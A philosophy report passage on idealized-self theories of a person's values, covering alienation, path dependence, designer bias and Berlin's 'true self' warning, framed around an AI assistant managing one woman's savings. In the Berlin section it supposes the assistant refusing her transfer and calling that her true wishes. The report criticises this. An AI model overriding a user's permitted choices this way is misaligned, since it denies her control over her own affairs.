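The third premise doesn't require Nora's idealized self to be the same person as Nora, so we don't have to resolve these conflicts to say what she values. Identity doesn't guarantee that what the idealized self wants will reveal Nora's values. The pill that makes someone want to kill people would leave her the same organism, with the same memories, but it would not reveal what she had valued all along. Identity doesn't seem necessary either. An exact copy of Nora made tonight would be a second person, but what the copy wanted after a good night's sleep would tell us a lot about what Nora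 values.

Psychological continuity is a more plausible requirement, since people normally carry their values from one day to the next in their memories, habits and attachments. But if each year of reflection changed Nora a little, three hundred such changes could leave her psychologically continuous with someone who shared none of her concerns. A defender needs a stronger requirement, such as direct overlap in what the two selves care about, or a series of changes each of which Nora would accept beforehand.

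The changes a person would accept may depend on how she thinks of herself. Register favours an *attitude-dependent* theory of identity, in which a person's survival through a change depends partly on whether she regards the result as herself. For example, a community that treats teleportation as travel could be right that its members survive it, while another community could be right that teleportation would kill its own members. Idealization may work in a similar way. If Nora thinks of her loyalty to friends as part of who she is, she could regard a process that ended it as a replacement. Someone who thinks of herself mainly as a person who follows arguments wherever they lead might accept the same process.

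### One mind and all its possible lives

The second premise is most plausible when the idealized self has full information, because such a self would have to know so much. Rosati describes the ideal as a "birds-eye point of view" that takes in all the points of view the person would have in her different possible lives. *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman 1988) examines Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy, which calls for vivid information, but a single fact can be vivid in more than one way. Nora could imagine the restaurant's failure as an empty dining room or as an empty bank account, and the two images might move her in different directions.

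Velleman, Sobel, Rosati and Loeb all doubted that anyone could accurately forecast every life open to them. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls the approach "unworkable". In one of his examples, a person could have had her first kiss with any of several people, and a fully informed adviser would need to know what each kiss would have been like. But after experiencing a few, the adviser could no longer experience another as someone who had never kissed anybody.

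The example combines two claims: some experiences can be judged only by someone who has had them, and having one can make it impossible to have another in the same way. If both are true, an adviser who lives the possible lives one after another will judge the later ones unfairly, because the earlier ones have changed her. Sobel considered giving her amnesia after each life so that she comes to the next one fresh. She would regain all her memories at the end and compare the lives.

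He found two problems with this. Suddenly remembering a life is different from living it. After remembering hundreds of lives, the adviser may have a perspective so unlike the one she had in any of them that she can't judge them properly. For example, a quiet life in a village might have seemed full to the woman who lived it but seem small to the adviser, who remembers so many others. The process might also drive the adviser mad. We could stipulate that she stays sane, but perhaps nobody enough like Nora to speak for her could stay sane through it.

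Rosati's version of the problem concerns character. In the simplest form of the argument, as she reviews it, choosing between lives is like choosing between licorice and peach ice cream, and eating licorice doesn't change what one likes. But someone might have to choose between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined obtuseness. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's paper, explains that a normal person needs a certain character to appreciate either life fully. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to change so completely between them that she had no personality of her own left to base a preference on. She would know what both lives were like, but her choice would no longer reflect Nora's perspective.

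Norlin replies that Rosati has shown only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that she is impossible. Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, an online analysis of Sobel's argument, collects several other replies. Stephen Campbell proposed in 2006 that the adviser compare lives in pairs and use a points system to deal with ties and circular rankings. The results might be imprecise, but so are our comparisons of ice cream flavours. Anton Tupa argued the same year that the adviser could judge a life accurately from facts about it, without taking the viewpoint of the person living it. Gwern's own reply is that Sobel's argument fails if we allow the adviser to make mistakes.

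Gwern's reply works only if the adviser's preferences are evidence of what is good for Nora. If those preferences made things good for her, there would be no independent fact for the adviser to be mistaken about. Campbell's reply can be made on either view, because a definition can leave some comparisons vague, just as "bald" has borderline cases.

Tupa's reply seems the most promising. If Nora became addicted to heroin, she would probably think another dose was a very good idea. Her adviser needs to know this, but doesn't need to feel the craving or give it any weight. The adviser could judge the addicted life by what Nora cares about now, including how she now feels about having such desires in future. This restores a perspective from which to choose, Nora's own. But the adviser would also be using her present concerns to judge lives that would teach her to care about something new. If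 Nora now has no interest in cooking, her adviser may underrate a life in which she would come to love it. The first-kiss problem therefore has little effect on comparisons between ordinary options, but remains serious for choices that would change what a person can appreciate.

### An adviser without the person's needs

Idealizing someone can also remove the need in question, as when idealized Nora has no reason to read the restaurant's accounts. This is what philosophers call the *conditional fallacy*, in which a theory explains a fact about a person by what would be true in some hypothetical situation, even though being in that situation would change the fact.

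The advice model avoids the mistake in simple cases like this one, but the problem can return in versions that ask what the idealized self would want the actual person to *want*. Suppose Nora would enjoy a surprise party. Her informed self can't sensibly want her to want this particular party, because then she would have to know about it and it wouldn't be a surprise. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, raises a more general difficulty for Railton. The informed self cannot want the actual person to have a desire that would be irrational for her, so we have to say how she could rationally acquire the desire. That limits the advice to what the informed self could reliably convey to her. Asking which option Nora should *get* avoids the difficulty but gives up Railton's direct link between her good and what she could be brought to want.

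The advice model also assumes that the adviser is on the person's side. Sobel's last objection in 1994 was that an adviser used to perfection might think the actual person would be better off dead. We sometimes think this way when we imagine having severe brain damage, because we compare that life with the one we have now. The adviser might make the same comparison and judge a good life not worth living. Yudkowsky replied that this bias may come from the way people weigh losses, which they typically feel about two to two and a half times as strongly as equal gains. Since this weighting makes preferences inconsistent, idealization would have to remove it anyway. Removing it might stop the adviser from seeing Nora's life as a terrible loss, but it would not ensure that the adviser cares about what Nora cares about.

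Rosati's other argument concerns that gap. Norlin gives the example of a woman who freely tells her friends about their faults. Her idealized self needs empathy to understand how this feels to them, and once it has empathy, it may want her to stop. If the woman has no empathy, she may see no reason to listen, just as someone who hates chocolate need not order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would want her to. Tact may still be a better way to treat her friends, but that is a moral claim, and Rosati is asking what is good for the woman.

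In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu (1997) replies that a person's ideals are among the things that motivate her. If the woman wishes she were kinder, the adviser's empathy fulfills a wish she already has, so the advice should matter to her. This answers Rosati's objection for people with the right ideals, but not if the woman is content to be blunt.

Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's diagnosis that the limitations removed by full information play "a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". Nora cares about her savings partly because she can't know what will happen to her, and she trusts her friend partly because she can't inspect everything her friend does. If she could foresee every bill and every betrayal, security and trust might not mean much to her. Murphy himself defends a simple desire theory with no information condition. That removes the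 alienation, but then we can't say that ignorance made Nora's desire a bad guide to her own good.

### Galaxy Joe, the novel and the machine

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggests that a fully informed version of himself might be very strange, and might need a brain the size of a galaxy to hold all the information. He imagines this "galaxy Joe" showing him an ideal world, in which complicated patterns of light bounce between tiny machines. Galaxy Joe can't explain the patterns' appeal, except to say that they are a little like happiness, though they apparently aren't conscious. Carlsmith could create this world or one full of happy puppies, and galaxy Joe tells him that choosing the puppies would be an enormous mistake.

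On the idealized-self view, if galaxy Joe is the right idealization, he is correct by definition. But Carlsmith can't tell whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or has become an alien. Carlsmith allows that galaxy Joe might be a different person, but thinks this may not matter, because psychological continuity could be enough. He worries about what the process has done to his values. He also asks what an ant would value if it had full information. We could perhaps turn an ant into a godlike mind by small steps, but few people would think this mind revealed what the ant had really valued.

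Two smaller cases show that the difficulty doesn't depend on enormous brains. In one, an altruist learns that a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists would do the same to him. The book contains no falsehoods or obvious errors in reasoning, so full information seems to require reading it. He now regards it as brainwashing, but after reading it he would think it had opened his eyes. In the other case, a machine produces bliss so intense that its users come to think time in it is the highest good. Someone who now cares more about friendship than pleasure would change her mind after trying it, perhaps because she had discovered how good the experience is, or perhaps because she had become addicted to it.

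Sobel's butter pecan reply doesn't settle either case. The altruist would endorse egoism after reading the book, just as the taster would endorse the ice cream, but the altruist would have given up concerns that now matter a great deal to him. His later approval can't show that the change was an improvement, since successful brainwashing could also make him approve of having been brainwashed.

One possible test rejects any influence that would have worked whatever its content. If an orator could talk a person into anything, the fact that he has talked her into egoism tells us little about her. But people also become attached to whichever town they grew up in, and we don't usually think this makes the attachment fake. The test might also allow the egoist novel, because a novel with a different message might not have changed her. A stricter test would allow only processes that the person would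 agree to beforehand, knowing exactly how they would change her. That protects her from the novel, but it also lets her refuse information merely because she doesn't want to know it.

Carlsmith concludes that a person may choose how much authority to give her hypothetical selves. He mentions a friend who worried that his idealized self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter novels. Carlsmith replies that the friend can reject that self, however it came about. This keeps a person from being bound by a stranger's values. But it gives up the idea that the idealized self *defines* a person's values, because they now depend partly on her choice to follow or reject that self, and she makes that choice in an ordinary state of mind.

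### When the order of learning matters

A person may also have more than one possible fully informed self. What people come to care about depends on whom they meet, what they read and in what order. Learning the same information in a different order can lead someone to care about different things, which is called *path dependence*.

Suppose Nora's idealization includes both reading the egoist novel and spending a week in her friend's kitchen. Before either, she has read the accounts, so her loyalty counts for +5 and the risk for −5. The week in the kitchen raises her loyalty by 2, but only if she is already fairly loyal. The novel reduces her loyalty to 2 unless it is already above 6, in which case the novel doesn't change it.

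| Order | Loyalty after the first | Loyalty after the second | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, then novel | 7 | 7 | +2, so invest |
| Novel, then kitchen | 2 | 2 | −3, so keep the money |

Each Nora ends up with the same information. If $\mathcal{I}_A$ is the effect of learning $A$ and $\mathcal{I}_B$ the effect of learning $B$, then

$$\mathcal{I}_A\big(\mathcal{I}_B(s)\big) \neq \mathcal{I}_B\big(\mathcal{I}_A(s)\big).$$

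Teaching a person everything at once doesn't obviously help, because we would still have to specify how her mind would combine it all, and different ways of combining it could produce different people.

Nobody has shown that the two Noras would converge if they kept learning, though a defender can hope that further reading would eventually change the egoist's mind. If desires don't follow from facts, as Hume thought, there is no general reason to expect them to converge.

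Carlsmith suggests that we could instead tolerate some indeterminacy. The two Noras disagree about the restaurant, but neither would bet her savings on a horse, and it seems unlikely that any plausible version of her would devote her life to eating bricks. We could then count a choice as a mistake if all the plausible versions reject it. This reply lets us keep using the idealized self to rule out bad options. But it doesn't resolve path dependence in Nora's case, because the versions disagree about the choice she has to make.

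### What calm removes

Even modest proposals usually describe the idealized self as calm. Norlin notes that Rosati, who rejects the requirement of full information, still describes "ordinary optimal conditions" in which a person is free from emotional distress. But some distress is part of the things people value most.

A man whose wife died a month ago may want to keep her voice on the answering machine and refuse to sell the house. He may make the same choices if calming him only stops him from weeping while he decides. But if it removes his grief altogether, including his tendency to feel the loss when he thinks of her, it also removes part of his love. We would hardly say he still loved her in the same way if nothing about her death could upset him.

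A defender could reply that love is a long-standing disposition and grief is only one of its effects, so calm can suppress the grief without changing the love. This is true of ordinary calm, since a mother who isn't worrying about her child this morning loves the child as much as ever. But the idealized self must also imagine the options vividly, and a mother who stays calm while imagining her child's death either isn't imagining it vividly or no longer cares in the same way. The requirements of calm and vividness can therefore conflict where people care most. Similarly, Brandt's repeated exposure might extinguish an irrational dread in the widower, but it might also wear down his grief, and the procedure alone gives no way to tell the two apart.

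Faith raises a related problem because it often includes a willingness to trust without checking, as do some friendships. Nora may feel that a loyal friend would invest without asking to see the accounts. Idealized Nora has seen them, so she can't trust her friend in that way. The advice model helps a little, because she could still advise actual Nora to trust. But she might not, since someone who knows how the venture will turn out may no longer see the point of trusting blindly. In the religious case, if a monk's God does not exist, a fully informed version of the monk would not want to spend his life serving God. Sobel could say that the monk never wanted to serve a God who wasn't there. That seems right about the worship, but it leaves open whether the monk would still want the discipline and the company of his brothers.

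We can't exempt every emotion that a person wants to keep. The widower might refuse a pill that ended his grief because taking it would feel like a betrayal, but someone with severe depression might also refuse treatment because he thinks his misery shows him the truth. The widower seems to differ because his grief responds to a real loss, and he can still understand his situation and weigh other things. Requiring that ability would be better than requiring calm. The widower could meet this requirement even while crying, though Nora might not meet it while tipsy.

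### Smaller idealizations

The most direct way to answer the alienation objection is to idealize less. Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply only to *full* information. If we ask what a person would want after learning everything she is capable of learning, the adviser no longer has to live every possible life or develop emotions that the person lacks. Fumagalli (2025) makes a similar choice. He defends informed preferences, as distinct from ideal ones, against five objections, including that nobody could feasibly reconstruct such preferences and that they depend on dubious normative commitments.

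Loeb's dilemma still applies to these smaller idealizations. A surgical patient in 1840 could not have learned that bacteria cause infection. If she wanted a famous surgeon who never washed his hands, she would still have wanted him after learning everything known at the time. On an account like Brandt's, her desire would be rational, although satisfying it might kill her. Loeb objects that restricting information to the science of a person's day makes what is good for her depend implausibly on when she lived.

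One possible solution is to limit information differently for means and ends. The patient wanted to live, and knowledge of bacteria bears on how to do that, even though it was far beyond her. So an AI could use everything it knows to choose means, but only modest reflection to work out ends. Donald Hubin's theory, which Sobel discusses, is close to this, since it counts only what a person actually wants for its own sake. If a person is disappointed when she gets something, that is a sign she never wanted it for its own sake. Separating means from ends handles poison, bad surgeons and misleading accounts. It helps less with a week in the kitchen, where learning about an option may change Nora's ends, so somebody still has to decide how much of that learning to allow.

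Carlsmith's trust in his hypothetical selves declines gradually in this way. He would readily listen to a version of himself that was not much cleverer than he is but could travel anywhere in space and time and look carefully at other people's lives. As that self builds new minds and whole civilizations to help it think, he becomes less sure that its conclusions have anything to do with him. The second premise of the alienation objection is therefore false of a Nora who has slept and read the accounts, but very likely true of one who has spent centuries with a galaxy-sized brain.

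### The idealized self as a source of evidence

Muehlhauser and Williamson replied differently in 2013, while discussing *personal CEV*, the extrapolated volition of a single person. They pointed out that philosophers such as Railton were trying to say what a person's good *is*, whereas an AI only needs to find out, accurately enough, what the person values. In this report's terms, they give the idealized self an evidential role. This makes the alienation objection much weaker. Nora's values have to be hers, but the evidence about them can come from someone else, just as a doctor can tell her that she is ill.

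Muehlhauser and Williamson then considered Sobel's four objections from 1994. The first was that a person has a different perspective at each time of her life, so she has many idealized selves, who may give conflicting advice. The second and third were that the adviser with amnesia might misjudge her remembered lives or go mad, and the fourth was that the adviser might think the actual person better off dead. They imagined an AI that extrapolates many versions of the person, from different starting times and along different paths, and lets them settle their conflicts by voting and bargaining. No version needs amnesia, because none has to live more than one life.

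They did not claim to have answered the fourth objection, since all the versions might look down on the person they came from. Each version may also misjudge some lives, because none will have lived them all. If most paths drove people mad, most versions chosen at random would be mad. And versions detailed enough to be useful might be conscious beings to whom the AI's designers owed something.

The evidential reply also leaves open what makes it true that Nora values something, since it treats the versions only as indications of what she values. It could be what she cares about now, or what she would care about after modest reflection. Without an answer, we can't tell how reliable the versions are. On this reply, a version's distance from Nora matters because it makes the evidence weaker and harder to check. If the assistant predicts that Nora will oppose the transfer after a night's sleep,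 it can ask her in the morning, but it can't check a prediction about what she would want in three hundred years that way.

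## How a designer's values enter the definition of the ideal

Nora has read the restaurant's accounts and is undecided. Loyalty to her friend counts for +5 and the risk to her savings for −5, so her score for investing is 0. Her assistant's designer still has to finish defining her idealized self. One designer adds that the idealized self imagines the consequences vividly. Nora then pictures her friend telling the staff that the restaurant is closing, her loyalty rises to +7, and her score becomes +2. Another designer adds that the idealized self judges dispassionately, as if advising a stranger. Her loyalty then falls to +3 and her score becomes −2. The assistant invests her savings under the first definition and leaves them in the bank under the second.

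The choice between the two additions decides the case, because it determines how much weight Nora gives her friend's need. Yet both look like neutral improvements to her thinking. Neither mentions friends or money, and neither designer needs to have had an opinion about the restaurant. If both additions are used and their effects add up, her loyalty returns to +5 and she is undecided again.

A definition was supposed to be neutral if a designer could fill in its details without judging how Nora ought to live. To meet that standard, the designer would need a reason to choose vividness or dispassion that does not depend on how much they think friendship should matter.

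### Why improve a preference at all?

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), the philosopher David Enoch challenged defenders of the idealized self to give such a reason. In his example, someone who wants to know the time from a watch might first charge the battery and have the mechanism cleaned, because a watch in good order is more likely to be right. But the watch can be right or wrong only because the time does not depend on it. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a dying battery could not make it wrong, so nobody would have this reason to charge it.

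If Nora's idealized preferences play a constitutive role, they determine what is valuable for her. Improving her thinking could bring her preferences closer to the truth about what is valuable for her only if that truth already existed, so a defender of the constitutive view can't justify the improvements in this way. A defender who gives the preferences only an evidential role can, but then has to say what they are evidence of.

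Sobel sets out the other reasons that Enoch considers. One is that theories of the idealized self give the right answers, since people often benefit from what they would want if they were informed. Enoch grants this for the sake of argument, but replies that many different theories could give the same answers, so a theory needs something else in its favour. Another reason, from the philosopher David Lewis, is that we already idealize. When we are unsure whether something would be good for us, we try to imagine it more fully and trust the desire that results. Enoch replies that we do this because we believe, perhaps wrongly, that there is something to find out. Our habit would then show only that we treat informed desires as evidence of what is good for us.

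Enoch accepts that his argument does not damage a revisionary theory, which admits that ordinary thinking about value is confused and proposes a replacement that keeps whatever can be defended. Sobel thinks this concession weakens Enoch's conclusion, because Lewis, Brandt and Railton all offered their theories in this spirit. The concession is less reassuring for someone designing an AI, because a revision has to leave some things out. A designer who keeps our respect for calm judgment will end up with a different theory from one who keeps our respect for emotional warmth.

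Sobel replies that idealization tracks what the options are like. How hot the kitchen is and how it would feel to lose the money are facts that don't depend on what Nora prefers. If she wants a share in the restaurant only because she has a false picture of it, then in a sense she doesn't want the real restaurant. In Sobel's ice-cream test, the tester can set up a fair comparison without knowing which flavour will win. So there can be a reason to choose one procedure over another before anyone knows the result.

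He also doubts that anyone adopted full information to rig the results. Critics often complain that nobody can know what a fully informed person would want, which would make full information useless for rigging. This is a fair defence of full information, but it doesn't extend to the smaller components that a designer would actually use. A designer can easily guess, for example, that dispassion will make Nora less inclined to risk her savings for a friend.

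Enoch also claims that anyone who bases value on desire should start with actual desires. He says such theories attract people because they connect what is good for a person with the person as she is. Idealization then looks like an ad hoc fix for cases where her actual desires give bad answers. Sobel replies that counting every actual desire is a poor way to keep this connection, because people feel alienated from some of their actual desires and usually don't feel alienated from the desires they would have if they knew more.

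### What accuracy can justify

Sobel's reply justifies showing Nora the accounts and making the consequences somewhat vivid, because a person who has never imagined being short of money may not know what she is risking. But the demand for accuracy applies to all the consequences. If Nora pictures her friend dismissing the staff, she should also picture a winter without savings. Suppose this makes the risk count for −7. Her score is then $7 - 7 = 0$, whereas the designer who had her imagine only one side of the choice got +2.

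Accuracy also justifies calming Nora if panic has convinced her that the restaurant is certain to fail. In the example, however, dispassion reduces her loyalty from 5 to 3 without changing any of her beliefs, so accuracy does not justify that reduction.

Empathy can mean understanding how somebody feels or caring about it. A swindler may understand his victims' feelings perfectly and use that understanding to cheat them. Accuracy might require Nora's idealized self to know how her friend would take a refusal, but it cannot determine how much she should care. Nor does accuracy justify requiring coherence. The person with circular preferences about pizza toppings could have tasted every topping many times and be mistaken about none of them.

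Sobel mentions another justification but sets it aside because defenders of idealization do not seem to have had it in mind. According to Hume, reason discovers what is true and false, and desires are neither. If a person forms desires in light of all the facts, reason has therefore influenced them as far as it can, and the person is more rational for having them. If rationality also requires consistency, this argument could justify coherence too. But the designer would then have to say what rationality requires. The philosopher Hallvard Lillehammer objects that the argument relies on normative notions, which the theory was meant to avoid.

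Fumagalli gives a more flexible answer. How much information and consistency a preference needs can vary with the person and the choice. It makes sense to require less when Nora chooses a sandwich than when she invests her savings. But someone still has to decide how much is enough in each case.

Some designers state their value judgements explicitly. Fumagalli quotes the economist John Harsanyi, who wanted to exclude "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice" from the preferences that count. Critics say this confuses what is morally good with what is good for the person, and both sides can see what they are arguing about. A requirement that the person be calm might also remove Nora's resentment of a wealthy cousin, but no one would have to defend removing it.

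In *Fittingness and Idealization*, Kauppinen agrees that Sobel has justified at most one aspect of idealization. He offers a broader justification, drawn from Hume and Adam Smith. People who act on their immediate reactions get into trouble by their own standards. They may end up with garish wallpaper, for example, or a broken marriage. To avoid this, they learn to discount some reactions and trust others. A point of view is ideal if adopting it is the most reliable way to avoid the trouble in question. The point of view of an impartial and sympathetic spectator is ideal for avoiding conflict between people, and that of an experienced and unprejudiced critic is ideal for avoiding boredom. Someone who keeps failing to get what she wants for herself needs information, concern for her future and coherent desires.

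This can justify components that accuracy can't. A man who keeps sending furious emails and regretting them has a good reason to trust his calmer reactions, even if he never got the facts wrong while angry. In Nora's case, though, dispassion protects her from people who talk her into things, while vividness protects her from neglecting people she loves, and she wants to avoid both problems. Her history might help, because if she has lent money to friends six times and regretted it five times, she has a personal reason to be wary of her warmer feelings. Without such a record, the designer has to judge which problem would be worse for her.

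The designer must also decide what kind of question Nora faces about investing in the restaurant, because an impartial spectator and an adviser concerned only with her interests might give different answers. Kauppinen accepts that solving one kind of problem can cause another. He grants, for example, that taking up the moral point of view could be boring, but he treats boredom as an aesthetic problem, so it does not count against that point of view. Dispassion could similarly save Nora's money and lose her a friendship, but the money and the friendship both matter to the same decision.

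Dorsey, a philosopher at the University of Kansas, argues that subjectivism, the view that a person's attitudes determine what is good for her, requires idealized attitudes, though not in the way most subjectivists think. He thinks critics and defenders have both overlooked the different roles idealization can play. So someone could reject Enoch's conclusion and still doubt that any of the usual lists of improvements is right.

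### A procedure that anyone should accept

Carlsmith asks what could give an idealization procedure its authority. The procedure might have a justification that does not depend on the person's attitudes, or it might be the one she actually endorses or would endorse after idealization.

Full information is the best candidate for a procedure that doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes. Once a person knows everything, she can't put off a decision to wait for more information. However, full information only gets Nora to 0. If knowing some of the facts couldn't settle how much she should care about loyalty and security, it is hard to see why knowing all of them would.

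A designer might try to solve this by telling Nora the truth about what is good for her. Fumagalli cites Sarch's objection that a theory becomes unilluminating if the information it requires a person to have includes the true theory of welfare. We would be defining Nora's good as what she would want if she knew what was good for her.

Many philosophers would have Nora seek *reflective equilibrium*, adjusting her general principles and her judgements about particular cases until they fit together. Carlsmith asks how much weight she should give to simple principles when they conflict with strong intuitions. In science, we can check which balance between the two leads to the truth. If there is no independent truth about value, a balance that succeeds in physics may not be right for Nora. For the same reason, Carlsmith asks why we should prefer the judgements she makes when calm to those she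 makes in the heat of the moment, and what a "bias" about value would depart from.

A similar dispute exists in political philosophy. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen refuses to list the capabilities that everyone has reason to value, and relies instead on a procedure of careful scrutiny that is meant to be neutral about what people end up valuing. Jansson (2016), in *Sen's Perfectionist 'Reason To Value'*, argues that this procedure cannot avoid perfectionist assumptions about which ways of living are better regardless of what people want. Requiring deliberation can itself favour people who live by deliberating over people who live by habit or tradition.

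### Letting the person set her own ideal

*Recognising the importance of preference change* argues that requiring calm expresses a meta-preference. If so, the designer could at least use Nora's meta-preferences instead of their own, by asking her which improvements she would trust. Her idealized self would feel things vividly if she thinks she is wisest when she feels most strongly, and would be dispassionate if she wishes she were harder to persuade.

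Rosati's *two-tier internalism* is a theory of this kind. As Sobel describes it, what matters is what a person would want under conditions that she finds authoritative, at least when she is sober and aware. This gives the actual person some control over the ideal and so answers part of the alienation objection. But Rosati, not Nora, limits that control to people who are sober and aware. The limit may be wise, but it keeps tipsy Nora from helping to choose the conditions.

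Nora's meta-preferences depend on her state of mind as much as her other preferences do. At breakfast she may want to be prudent, and at 11 pm she may wish she were less timid. Bernheim and Rangel raised this problem about a person choosing which of her own choices should count. If we need an idealization to settle her conflicting meta-preferences, we can't use those meta-preferences to choose it.

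It is also unclear why meta-preferences should have special authority. Sobel mentions Michael Smith's argument that Humean theories, which base a person's reasons on her desires, cannot explain why a desire about desires should prevail over a stronger ordinary desire. Suppose the accounts were so good that the risk counted for only −3 against Nora's loyalty of 5, giving her a score of +2. She also has a mild wish, of strength 1, not to be someone who does things out of loyalty. If the designer uses this wish as a filter, it removes her loyalty and her score falls to −3. If the designer treats it as one more consideration, her score is $5 - 3 - 1 = +1$, and she still favours investing. *Recognising the importance of preference change* warns about weak meta-preferences, which counts against the filter here but does not settle how much weight the wish should have.

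Some meta-preferences seem obviously right. One of the paper's examples is a person with racist instincts who wishes not to have them. But a man whose upbringing taught him to be ashamed of loving other men may also wish that he didn't love them. Both people disown one of their own responses, yet many readers will side with the meta-preference in the first case and with the response in the second. Their moral views probably explain the difference, since the two cases have the same structure.

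How a designer asks the question can also affect the answer. The paper cites evidence that people resolve conflicts among their preferences differently depending on their circumstances, their company and how somebody presents the issue. Nora might say no if asked whether she wanted feelings to cloud her judgement, and also say no if asked whether she wanted to make decisions about her friends without feeling anything. Her two answers would support opposite components.

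Finally, if her chosen procedure defines the standard, we can't say that she chose the wrong procedure. Carlsmith imagines people who would fix their beliefs and values early and never hear another argument. If we object that they would not choose this if they had thought about it more, we are appealing to their idealized attitudes.

### Why self-endorsement is too easy

Asking which procedure Nora would choose after idealization is circular unless we say which idealization we mean. Carlsmith compares it to deciding how a group should vote by holding a vote under the best voting system. To avoid the circle, we could require only that a procedure be *self-endorsing*, so that a person who had gone through it would approve of it. Let $\mathcal{I}_P(s)$ be the state that procedure $P$ produces from Nora's actual state $s$. Then $P$ is self-endorsing if

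$$P \succ_{\mathcal{I}_P(s)} Q \quad \text{for every rival procedure } Q.$$

Both of Nora's procedures could pass this test. Vivid Nora might be glad that she finally understood what her friend stood to lose. Dispassionate Nora might be relieved that she didn't let sentiment cost her the savings. Each judges her procedure by the priorities it gave her, so her approval doesn't independently support it.

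A terrible procedure can also be endorsed by the person it produces. In Carlsmith's extreme case, someone is brainwashed into wanting nothing but paperclips. She can endorse the brainwashing because without it she would have made fewer paperclips. Requiring self-endorsement would probably rule out a procedure that worked by lying to a person and left her with a passion for honesty. But since brainwashing can pass this test, a designer can't use it to determine which procedure has authority.

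A designer can keep adding checks without reaching a natural place to stop. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of a person thinking for a thousand years, with another ten reviewing every step. The designer could always ask for a hundred copies, or for someone to review the reviewers. If nothing independent of the procedure makes its answer right, the designer has to choose which stage to treat as final.

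The endless checking would matter less if every reasonable procedure led to the same verdict, as may happen for many choices. When the procedures disagree, someone has to decide which hypothetical self to trust, and on Carlsmith's view that decision partly creates the person's values. An assistant could let Nora decide. If the assistant or its designer decided for her, they would be creating some of her values while claiming to discover them.

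### Finding one's own values deep inside other people

Designers may also introduce their own values when they predict what someone's idealized self would want. Experiments on the "true self", who someone supposedly is deep down, suggest how this could happen.

Newman, Bloom and Knobe reported three studies in *Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014). Participants first read about people whose behaviour had changed, for better or worse, and judged how far the new behaviour showed who the person really was. They were more likely to see the true self in a change they considered morally good. Because this could have reflected a general belief that people are good at heart, the researchers also used changes about which liberals and conservatives disagree. They found that participants' own moral values influenced where they saw the true self.

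Another study concerned a man whose beliefs and feelings about homosexuality conflicted. In one version he believed it was wrong but was attracted to men. In the other he believed it was acceptable but had negative feelings about it. Participants' judgements about the man's true self depended on which side they approved of, and they did not consistently favour either beliefs or feelings. If designers think the same way, a designer may trust Nora's feelings when they favour loyalty but her cool judgement when her feelings favour revenge, without noticing the switch.

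In a 2018 paper, De Freitas and colleagues tested how widespread the belief in a good true self is. They compared people in the United States with people in three more interdependent cultures, Russia, Singapore and Colombia, and found effects of similar size in all four countries. Americans with a low opinion of humanity also tended to think that people were good deep down. These results replicate the finding that people see the true self as good, but they are weaker support for the finding about liberals and conservatives, which matters more here.

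Strohminger and Nichols, in *Neurodegeneration and Identity* (2015), asked people close to patients with frontotemporal dementia, Alzheimer's disease or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis whether the patient still seemed to be the same person. Changes in moral character did the most to make a patient seem like someone else, while memory loss had no measurable effect. This shows that morality matters a great deal to how people see someone's identity, but the study didn't test whether the respondents were applying their own moral views.

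The evidence about designers is indirect. Most of these participants were judging strangers in short stories, and the researchers asked about the true self, not about what a person would want if she were calm and informed. The participants' own values may have less influence on answers to the second question, particularly when information would obviously change someone's mind. Those values can have more influence when the facts leave a person undecided, as they do with Nora.

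Strohminger, Knobe and Newman concluded in a 2017 review that people also see their own true selves as good. This is less of a problem. If Nora believes that deep down she is a loyal friend, her belief reflects her own values, which are the ones the assistant is meant to serve.

### Berlin's warning

In the lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), the philosopher Isaiah Berlin described how the idea of a "real" self can justify oppression. Someone divides a person into a rational higher self that knows what is good and a lower self that has the desires she actually expresses. He then claims to know what the higher self wants. When he forces her to do it, he says he is only helping her do what she really wants.

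Berlin accepted that we may sometimes be justified in coercing people for a goal they would pursue themselves if they were more enlightened. But he objected to denying that this is coercion. He called it a "monstrous impersonation" to equate what a person would choose if she were something she is not with what she actually chooses.

Suppose the assistant refuses to make Nora's transfer. If it tells her that it is overruling her because it expects her to regret the investment, she knows that she has lost an argument about her own money, and she can complain or use another bank. If it instead tells her that it is carrying out her true wishes, it treats her protest as a mistake about what she wants. It could then count every further protest as more evidence that the wine is affecting her judgment.

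A defender of the idealized self can accept all of this, since the assistant could use Nora's idealized self to advise her and still obey her. Berlin's warning then applies only to designers who treat a theory of her values as authority over her money. They are most likely to do so when the definition contains words such as "true" or "authentic", which make disobeying her sound like a way of respecting her. A safer name for the result would be "our estimate of what you would want if you were calm and had read the accounts".

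### The rational agent inside

*Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) criticizes a related assumption in behavioural economics. Behavioural economists have shown that people's choices depend on apparently irrelevant things, such as which dish comes first in a cafeteria. Many of them respond by trying to work out what a person would choose without errors of reasoning, attention or self-control. The paper argues that this *preference purification* treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, so that removing the faults reveals the agent's consistent preferences.

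They argue that psychology gives no reason to expect such an agent. A diner might take cake when the cake comes first and fruit when the fruit does. He may know all about both dishes, have excellent self-control, and still find whichever he sees first more appealing. Even if we corrected every error in his reasoning, his choice might still depend on the order. An economist who insists that he must have a single real preference is adding a consistency that isn't in the diner's psychology, and may be tempted to assume that the real preference is for fruit.

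In Nora's case, the objection is that she might still favour investing when tipsy and oppose it when stressed, even if her errors were corrected and she was well informed in both states. A designer who requires her to give the same answer both times can't say that the requirement came from her.

An AI cannot avoid the problem by observing more of a person's behaviour. *Recognising the importance of preference change* cites a formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), who showed that observation alone cannot reveal both a person's preferences and how rational she is. Someone has to make normative assumptions first. Suppose that Nora gives money to friends only after drinking. Her bank statements would look the same whether she wants to be generous but is too timid when sober, or wants to save but is reckless when drunk.

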